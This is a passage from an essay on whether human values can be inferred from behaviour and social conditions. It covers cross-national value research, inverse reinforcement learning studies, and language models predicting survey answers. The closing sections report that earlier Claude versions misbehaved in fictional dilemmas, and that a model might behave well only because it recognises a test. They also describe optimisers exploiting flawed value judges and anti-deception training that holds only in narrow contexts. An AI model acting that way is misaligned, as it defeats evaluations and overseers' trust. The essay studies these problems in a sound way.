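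The experiment has other weaknesses. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance, and they recruited farmers through the farms' division leaders instead of sampling them at random. The result for rabbits and carrots appeared only after they controlled for differences such as age and mothers' education. They also studied only two farms. Both belonged to the same state organisation, which introduced policies at nearly the same time in each, but another difference between them, such as the character of an early manager, could still have affected everyone on one farm.

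Even so, this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of northern and southern China, which differ in climate, history and family structure. It also suggests that conditions can change values within one lifetime. About 38% of the participants from the rice farm had grown no rice that year because of a water shortage, but this made no measurable difference to their answers. They may have kept habits from earlier years or learned from the people around them. A learner would therefore need to know about the community and its past as well as each person's current work.

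Economic shocks provide some evidence about upbringing. Kotschy and Sunde (2026), in *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality*, cite research showing that severe recessions during adolescence affect people's attitudes and preferences. They also cite evidence that preferences form early and then stay fairly stable, which must be true for a rule based on childhood conditions to work.

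### Threat and strict norms

Research on threat and social norms is the nearest real counterpart to the example of Aster and Birch. A 2011 study by Michele Gelfand and colleagues measured how "tight" 33 nations were, meaning how strictly people in each nation enforced its norms. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, explain that the measure used six questions about how people should behave. It overlapped only modestly with collectivism and predicted differences that collectivism did not, such as a history of social conflict. Nations that have faced more war and disaster tend to have stricter norms, perhaps because strict norms help people cooperate in an emergency.

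Researchers have found similar patterns over time. The article in The Conversation notes that infectious disease became rarer in the United States over the past century, until the COVID-19 pandemic, while norms loosened. But many other things, including incomes, schooling and family size, also changed steadily over that century, so the match between the two trends is weak evidence that one caused the other.

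Strict norms may also make values harder to infer from behaviour. Smith and Bond describe a comparison of 49 nations in which a measure of how much people valued autonomy was more closely linked to helpful behaviour where norms were loose than where they were tight. One possible reason is that people in tight nations help because others expect it, whatever they privately value. A learner there might therefore have to rely more on what people say in confidence.

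Different dangers also seem to have different effects. In *Ecology of Freedom*, Kusano and Kemmelmeier (2018) tested several competing theories in 150 countries, using measures of political, press and economic freedom. Countries with more infectious disease had less democracy and less press freedom. Countries with more deaths and injuries from natural disasters had more political and press freedom, but only if they were poor. Harsh climates had none of the effects predicted for them.

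Earlier studies of disasters also found effects in opposite directions. Kusano and Kemmelmeier cite one in which people in Japan became more concerned for others after major earthquakes, and another in which American parents chose more unusual baby names, a sign of individualism, after disasters became more frequent. A learner that rated wars, epidemics and floods on a single scale of danger from 0 to 10 could get the direction of an effect wrong. It would also have to take into account that a free press reflects what a government allows, which may differ from what its people value.

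### Countries that are not separate cases

Most of this evidence compares countries, and countries copy one another. Suppose that settlers from Aster founded four island societies, settlers from Birch founded four more on Birch's dangerous frontier, and all eight kept their founders' exchange rates. Danger would match the rate almost perfectly across the ten societies. But eight of the rates would be copies, so a researcher would have little more evidence than Aster and Birch alone provide. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the nineteenth century.

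Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often resemblance between neighbouring or culturally related nations leads to false findings. They generated data for 236 nations in which two measures had no effect on each other but neighbouring nations strongly resembled one another on both. A standard analysis should find a false connection about 5% of the time, but it did so in up to 77% of these datasets. Controlling for latitude left the rate above 50%, and controlling for continent left it at 35%. Resemblance through shared cultural ancestry, estimated from relationships between languages, produced false connections up to 36% of the time.

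Claessens and colleagues found that only 8% of 50 highly cited papers on cultural values tried to control for this. When they reanalysed twelve published findings with better controls, half were no longer clearly different from zero, including two of the six findings about values.

Four of the six findings about values therefore survived, which is better than one might expect from the simulations. Claessens and colleagues mostly reanalysed the simplest version of each finding, and a result that is no longer clear may still be true. Strict controls can also hide real effects. If danger does change values, and neighbouring countries face the same dangers, some of the resemblance between neighbours is the effect the researcher is looking for. The estimate of 20% already allows for proximity and shared history, but its reliability depends on how well the method separates these from the effects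 of conditions.

One theory holds that people in places with many parasites avoid strangers and stick to familiar customs, because outsiders may carry infections to which the group has no resistance. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) examined eight cultural traits that earlier work had linked to parasites, using data from up to 50 countries. In a simple analysis, seven of the eight were correlated with both of its measures of disease. Some of these correlations weakened or disappeared when the analysis accounted for the relatedness of the countries and the distance between them. The estimated effect of past disease on democracy, for example, shrank from −8.8 to −0.6.

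Other connections arose because cultural traits are correlated with each other. More authoritarian countries had more disease, but they were also more traditional, and disease did not help predict authoritarianism once the researchers accounted for traditionalism. Of the three remaining traits, traditionalism was better predicted by the number of bird and mammal species than by disease, and religiosity and collectivism were better predicted by latitude. Bromham and colleagues conclude that these comparisons give no special reason to think that parasites shaped culture, although other kinds of evidence might. *Neighbours and relatives* similarly finds that resemblance between neighbours can often explain correlations that researchers had interpreted as causal.

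A learner that only has to predict the values of a country nobody has surveyed could still use the number of bird species, since a correlation can be informative without being causal. It could make even better use of the resemblance between neighbouring and related societies. Claessens and colleagues found that proximity and shared ancestry often accounted for more than half of the variation between nations in values and economic development. If Cedar's people speak a language closely related to Aster's, that may be a better guide to their exchange rate than the dangers they grew up with. Galton's problem is therefore much more serious for a scientist testing a theory than for a learner making a forecast.

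When conditions change, the learner does need to know what caused a society's values. Suppose a vaccine eliminates Cedar's worst disease. If disease made its people collectivistic, they should gradually become less so, but if they inherited their collectivism from the society that founded Cedar, it may not change. The loss of a few bird species should not make them less traditional.

### Differences within countries

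Most disagreement about values is between people in the same country, which national conditions can't explain. Smith and Bond report that only 6 to 26% of the variation in individuals' values, depending on the value, lies between nations. If conditions explain about 20% of that, they explain about 1 to 5% of the variation among all individuals (0.2 × 6% and 0.2 × 26%). This estimate is rough because the 20% is an average that covers much more than values, but it is similar to the 2 to 3% that Talhelm and Dong found for crops.

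The Global Preferences Survey shows a similar pattern in economic preferences. In 2012, about 80,000 people in 76 countries answered questions about their patience, willingness to take risks, trust, generosity, and readiness to repay kindness or punish unkindness. These questions had predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. Armin Falk and colleagues, who ran the survey, reported in 2018 that preferences differed more within countries than between them.

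Some social conditions don't even predict the national averages. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* combined the survey's answers from 27,125 people in 27 countries with a measure of relational mobility, which is how freely people can form new relationships and leave old ones. The data did not support the idea that people are kinder where their friends can easily leave them for someone else.

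Part of the variation within countries is probably noise. People who misread a question or answer in a bad mood add to the apparent disagreement within a country, but their errors mostly cancel out in the national average. The true share of variation between nations may therefore be somewhat larger than these figures.

Variation within countries also doesn't refute a rule about upbringing, because people in the same country grow up in different conditions. Someone from a violent district of a safe country may have had a more dangerous childhood than most people in Birch. National averages don't show these differences, so a rule based on each person's history might predict much more than one based only on their country's. Researchers would have to test such a rule on individuals because, as Smith and Bond warn, a pattern among nations need not hold among the people in them.

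### Whether values are converging

If the same conditions produce the same values everywhere, countries' values should become more alike as their conditions do. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared 76 countries using World Values Survey responses from more than 400,000 people between 1981 and 2022. Countries became more different on 27 of 40 values. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and grew by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. The share of people who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

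This divergence slowed over time. In the 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values became more distinctive from the 1990s to the 2000s, but not from the 2000s to the 2010s. Countries in the same region also grew more alike in their values. Divergence alone doesn't count against a rule based on conditions, since nobody has shown that countries' conditions have become more similar overall. But the same change in conditions went with different changes in values, which is a more serious difficulty for such a rule.

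Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Over the same period, Canadians' average rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner that attributed this rise to wealth would have predicted an equal rise in Hong Kong, from 0.29 to 0.54. The rating there rose to 0.44, so the prediction would have been off by 0.10, but still closer than a prediction of no change. For another value, the same method would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The share of people who considered responsibility an important quality in a child fell from 53% to 47% in Canada but rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong.

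Jackson and Medvedev found the same problem more widely. Richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but they found no clear sign of this in Asia or Africa. A rule could allow for the difference by giving wealth a separate effect in each region, but that would mean estimating more numbers, each from fewer countries. Region may also be a proxy for something more specific, such as religion or political history. Hong Kong, for example, passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

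Kotschy and Sunde's study of men and women gives another reason not to use differences between countries to forecast change within them. Earlier studies had found that men and women differ more in patience, trust and similar preferences in richer and more equal countries. A learner that relied on this pattern would predict that the differences grow as countries develop. Using the Global Preferences Survey and answers from 380,000 people in the World Values Survey, Kotschy and Sunde compared people born in different decades within each country. They found smaller gaps among younger people, with an average fall of about 22% between those born in the 1950s and those born in the 1980s.

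They also cite their own earlier evidence that economic and social preferences have become more similar worldwide among people born later. This need not contradict Jackson and Medvedev, who found the sharpest divergence on subjects such as homosexuality, divorce and obedience. People in two countries could become equally patient and trusting while disagreeing more about divorce. A learner would then need separate rules for different values, and the rules that worked for patience might be little help with freedom and cohesion.

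### What conditions leave unexplained

If conditions account for about 20% of the differences between countries, the other 80% may come partly from conditions outside the nine, such as schooling or past wars, and partly from effects that don't follow a straight line. Some of it must be survey error, and some may be accidents of history that no rule could predict. The sceptic's premise that the environment doesn't supply what behaviour leaves out is therefore partly right. The environment supplies some of it, but far too little to determine a society's exchange rates.

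But a value may be easy to learn from the people who hold it even if nobody can predict it from conditions, just as the words of a language are easy to learn from its speakers. Interviewers had asked Pakistanis whether they valued obedience, so Jackson and Medvedev could find out how many did without a theory of Pakistan's history.

Votes can do the same for Cedar. When the typical remainder was half a unit, Cedar's first few votes counted four times as much as the rule. With a remainder of a whole unit, they count sixteen times as much, which moves the best estimate from 2.15 to 2.22. The estimate from the votes alone was 2.25, so the rule now makes hardly any difference. A weak rule mainly means that the learner has to observe each society, and often each person, for longer. The learner still faces all the problems of inferring values from choices, but a weak rule doesn't make them worse.

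The unexplained part matters most when there is nobody to observe. A system that plans for people who will be born in fifty years can't ask them anything or count their votes, and it has no data from countries with the conditions they will live in. It could forecast some of their values from those of their parents, but it would often be wrong. A careful planner would therefore avoid commitments that those people could not reverse once they were old enough to vote.

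## What AI systems have learned about human values

A machine can try to learn people's values by observing what they do. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents recordings of two groups of Americans playing a video game to see whether the agents could learn how generous each group was.

### Generosity in a kitchen game

Of the 300 participants, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of *Overcooked* in which they had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. In the kitchen next door, a second cook had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which helped the other cook but took time. The second cook was a computer program, though participants thought it was another player. It asked for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

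In the first round, Latino participants gave away about one onion for every four soups they delivered (an average of 0.24 per soup), and White participants about one for every seven (0.14). Players differed much more within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. These figures imply that group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation between individuals, not much more than the 2 to 3% that rice and wheat accounted for in Ningxia. An agent that had learned the Latino average perfectly would still predict any one Latino player's behaviour poorly. Men shared more than women, and women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones. Oliveira and colleagues report that the difference between the groups remained after they controlled for gender.

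The researchers then applied IRL to 2,958 short sequences from the first round. Each started when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Players gave the onion away in 476 of them. A neural network assigned each situation a reward based on 18 numbers describing things like where the cook stood and whether the other cook had an onion. A simulated cook learned to play for that reward, and the researchers adjusted the network until the simulated cook behaved like the real players. They did this separately for each group.

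In the learned rewards, an onion in the other cook's hands is worth 0.27 times as much as an onion in one's own pot for the Latino group, and 0.08 times as much for the White group. This is the only trade-off between people that the agents learned.

Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the agents could apply what they had learned in new situations. They first rearranged the kitchen in six ways, so that helping took more steps than cooking in some layouts and fewer in others. Without further training, the agent that had learned from Latino players valued sharing more, relative to cooking, in all six. In the second test, the agent started with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2, and both had to pay 1 or 2 units at every step. On paydays the richer agent received 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one received 2. At each of 100 steps, the richer agent could keep its money or donate one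 unit. Over 100 runs, the agent with the Latino group's weight donated more often.

The money test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers manually set the reward for the other agent having money equal to the reward for the other cook having an onion, so the agents did not have to discover the similarity. No human played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more money than the White ones. Participants received a flat fee however many soups they made, and someone who gives away onions in a game may be much less willing to give away money. The researchers mention Maasai men who played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local gift-giving custom. In a University of Washington article, senior author Rajesh Rao expects the method to improve with more data from more cultures. The article also says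 the method still needs testing with competing values and in real situations.

Participants' generosity also changed during the experiment. In the second round they worked in the worse kitchen, and the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. When they returned to the better kitchen in the third round, those it had helped gave away roughly twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others gave about the same number. Because the program chose whom to help at random, its help almost certainly caused the increase. The agents had learned only from the first round, so they would have underestimated how much the participants who received help gave in the third. But the change was regular, so a learner could allow for it by recording who had recently received help. It would not need to decide whether help had made people more generous or whether they had always believed in returning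 favours.

### Learning several weights at once

Stanley and colleagues tried to measure several social motives together by having participants choose how to divide points with another player. They compared 526 formulas using the choices of 73 students. The best formula describes each person with seven numbers. Four are weights on one's own points, the other player's points, being behind and being ahead. The other three are exponents, which allow a gain of four points to count for more or less than four times a gain of one.

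With these exponents, the exchange rate depends on the stakes. Leaving aside any feelings about inequality, someone with the average weights and exponents would value one point for themselves about 14 times as much as one point for the other player, but four points for themselves only about 7 times as much as four for the other player. The average of nine to one that Stanley and colleagues report comes from only 30 participants, after they excluded anyone with a negative weight on either player's points. About a third of all participants had a negative weight on the other player's points. A few very selfish people can also raise the average substantially. The same 30 participants gave their own points an average of 76% of the combined weight, or about three to one.

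The researchers checked their method by simulating 73 people with known weights, who made 60 choices each. With a one-number formula, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The average correlation fell to 0.63 with seven numbers and 0.44 with nine. In the seven-number formula, the weights on the two players' points had correlations of 0.83 and 0.86, but two of the exponents were below 0.4. Sixty choices were therefore enough for a reasonable estimate of how generous someone was, but not of how their selfishness varied with the stakes. Better-chosen questions would probably help, since the computer picked these at random.

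Participants also knew they might meet the same player again, so some of their apparent concern for others could have been a way to get better treatment later. That would make it a derived value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who modelled the driver choosing between a city route and a highway, also tested their method on more familiar values. The method first learns what each value means in practice from thousands of comparisons, each rating how much better one course of action is than another on that value alone. It then uses IRL to infer how much weight an agent gives each value. In a simulation where firefighters had to balance sound professional practice against saving as many people as possible at any risk, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

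The other simulation used a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the learner sometimes found the wrong weights but still predicted the drivers' preferences well.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
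| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The errors arose because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants one usually gets the other. The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability, but a machine using the learned weights would give up a third of a unit of efficiency to gain one unit of sustainability. This hardly matters on these roads, but if the driver bought an electric car and the link between speed and fuel changed, the machine could start choosing slow routes that the driver disliked. This is the general problem of observing only one environment, and it appeared here even though every other condition was favourable.

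Those conditions were very favourable. The simulated agents always acted on their values, apart from some built-in randomness, and gave each value a fixed weight. The researchers supplied the list of values and assumed that everyone understood them in the same way. To infer the weights, the learner also had each agent's exact policy, whereas a real learner would have only a limited sample of behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they next aim to find a real setting with enough data to test the method.

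### Learning from how people arrange things

Shah and colleagues introduced the idea of inferring people's preferences from their surroundings. In one of their simulations, a robot learned to walk round Alice's vase. In another, Alice had two batteries and a toy train that needed them. When the robot arrived, the train was running and one battery was gone. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run, and gave it the second battery. Two other methods, designed to avoid side effects, treated using up the battery as damage and let the train stop. But the robot also inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, because that would explain the missing battery almost as well.

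Shah and colleagues' method had to consider every past that could have led to the present, which is possible only in a tiny world. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to work backwards from an observed state, guessing at each step what had probably happened just before. In tests on simulated bodies, the learner reached about 35% of the score of a system trained directly to run when given one snapshot of a running "cheetah", and about 52% when given ten. A simpler method, which only tried to keep the body in a similar state, reached 49% from one snapshot, so reasoning about the past added little here. Such reasoning mattered more in Shah and colleagues' small worlds, where the simpler method failed several times.

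The state of a room may also reflect how much time its owner has to clean it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean. A robot that inferred that Bob likes the mess would preserve it.

Later researchers avoided this problem by asking people to arrange things as they liked. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), 72 online workers each arranged six sets of household objects in a simulated home. Where all the shelves were alike, they paid more attention to which objects belonged together than to which shelf they used. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, describe such choices with four considerations: whether an object fits the space, how easy it is to reach, whether it belongs with its neighbours, and whether people would expect to find it there. When they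 gave a planning program participants' own weights on these four, it produced arrangements close to the participants' own. A few considerations therefore seem to account for many decisions about where to put household objects, though such decisions are a small part of life.

### Language models as predictors of people

Language models learn from a much larger record, which includes people's arguments, confessions, advice and survey results as well as their choices. Developers usually train them further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. Their sampling method favours this result, because they started from four papers about learning from preferences and searched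 for papers that cited them. Even so, the review suggests that much of this research does not make the distinction that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw between preferences and values.

One way to test what a model has learned is to have it answer as a particular person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that they scored the model against how consistently people repeated their own answers. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later about 81% of the time, and the model matched their answers about 69% of the time, for a score of 85%. The interviews were considerably more useful than demographic facts such as age and race,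 which gave models a score of about 71%.

Comparing the model's accuracy with people's own consistency makes the model look slightly better than it is, because a predictor can match people's answers more often than people repeat them. If someone has a settled view on each yes-or-no question but carelessly gives the opposite answer 11% of the time, their answers to the same question on two occasions will agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A predictor that knew their settled views would match 89% of their answers.

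Consistent answers also don't show that a model is accurate. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to duplicate personality questions about 73% of the time, while one model it tested did so 54% of the time and another 99%. When researchers reworded questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. A model that never changes its answer may fail to reflect that people have no settled view on some questions.

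Predicting individuals and reproducing a population can also require different answers. Suppose that 70% of Aster's people support a law and a model can't tell which ones. If it predicts that everyone supports the law, it will be right about 70% of them, but it will describe a society without any opposition. If it randomly assigns support to 70% of people, it will get the split right but be right about only

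0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of individuals. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this kind of conflict in practice, where prompts that improved the match with individuals could worsen the match with the population. A planner that used the first kind of prediction could conclude that nobody in Aster would mind.

In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models tried to answer as each of 30 real people who rated the Lithuanian statement for "I don't like changes" from 1 to 5. For 29 of the models, average answers varied less from person to person than the people's own answers did, with a typical spread of 0.55 compared with 0.83. Some narrowing is reasonable, since a cautious forecaster who knows little about people will stay close to the average. The bigger problem was that most models relied heavily on whether a person had described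 changes as relevant to them, and treated anyone who hadn't as disliking change.

### People and countries outside the training data

A model may do well on a survey because the results were in its training data. The most useful tests for Cedar's case therefore cover people, countries and conditions that were not in that data.

Park and colleagues' participants meet the first requirement, because their interviews were new and the model had to predict answers it had not been given. For countries, *Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which models' answers to the World Values Survey varied too little and were biased in ways that depended on the topic. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), Yong Cao and colleagues trained models on survey answers from some countries and tested them on others. These models predicted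 the spread of answers in the new countries better than models without this training, though the task was hard even for the best of them, especially when the questions were new too. But the countries were new only to this last stage of training. A model trained on a country's novels, newspapers and histories already has a good deal of evidence about its values, while nobody has written anything about Cedar.

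The nearest evidence on how conditions affect values comes from survey experiments that change what people read before they answer. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects in 70 American survey experiments. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so the model can't have been remembering the results. This is strong evidence that a model can predict how Americans' stated attitudes respond to a new message. It is much weaker evidence about how a lifetime under new conditions would change what people value, which no survey experiment can test.

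These results are strong evidence against the claim that human values have no pattern a machine could learn. They don't show that a model can predict how much of one value people would trade for another. Someone could predict most of Aster's answers about whether freedom and cohesion matter without knowing that Aster wants three units of one in exchange for one unit of the other.

### Knowing values and pursuing them

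In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already weakened one of the older fears about AI. He read writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, as saying that it would be very hard to specify a function that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones. One of their illustrations was an enchanted broom whose only goal is to fill a cauldron, and which floods the workshop to make sure the cauldron is full. GPT-4 could identify the flood as a bad outcome and explain why. Barnett thought that its judgement of ordinary cases was close to a typical person's, and that engineers could use such a model as the function these writers had expected to be so hard to specify.

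Barnett claimed that one part of the task had turned out easier than they expected, and that they should be more optimistic as a result. He did not say they had predicted that advanced AI would fail to understand people, and he accepted that making a system act on a good function was a separate problem.

Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into an AI's preferences is different from getting them into its predictions, and that he and his colleagues had always worried about the first. There is good evidence for this. *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, made the same distinction, as did Soares in 2015. But some of their older arguments, including the one about 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description, concern how hard it is to state human values completely. Barnett seems right that a model that can judge millions of cases nobody wrote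 down has made that problem easier.

How much this helps depends on how engineers use the model's judgements. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in every thousand harmful plans it considers. A person who asks it about ten harmful plans has about a 1% chance of getting a wrong approval. A powerful system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a thousand that the model approves, and if those plans also get the highest scores, it will choose one of them. A model that agrees with people about ordinary cases may therefore still be a poor target for an optimiser, as the recogniser of happy faces was in Hibbard's proposal. Barnett's critics can make this point without denying that the model understands human values as well as most people do.

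Barnett thinks models already understand human values fairly well, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to understand them. Their agreement that AI can understand human values matters more to the argument that values are too arbitrary to learn than this part of their dispute does.

### Whether trained values carry over

Developers can try to make a model pursue the human values it knows about by training it to behave well, but they can't train it on every situation it will meet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published evidence that this training sometimes carries over to new situations but often doesn't.

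The more encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, which reports experiments on older Claude models. The researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas where earlier versions had misbehaved. Its rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero, although giving advice is a very different task from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why. Training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits.

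One would expect that contrast if reasons generalise better than examples, as they did in the case of Miriam's flu vaccination. A model that has learned why an action is wrong can apply that reason to a case that looks quite different. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, since the kinds of training also differed in other ways. A model might also behave well in fictional dilemmas because it recognises them as tests.

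Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside the models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the kinds of training that carry over best, while Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. Together they give some support to Yudkowsky's distinction, since a model can explain in any context why deceiving someone is wrong, but its training against deception may work in only some contexts.
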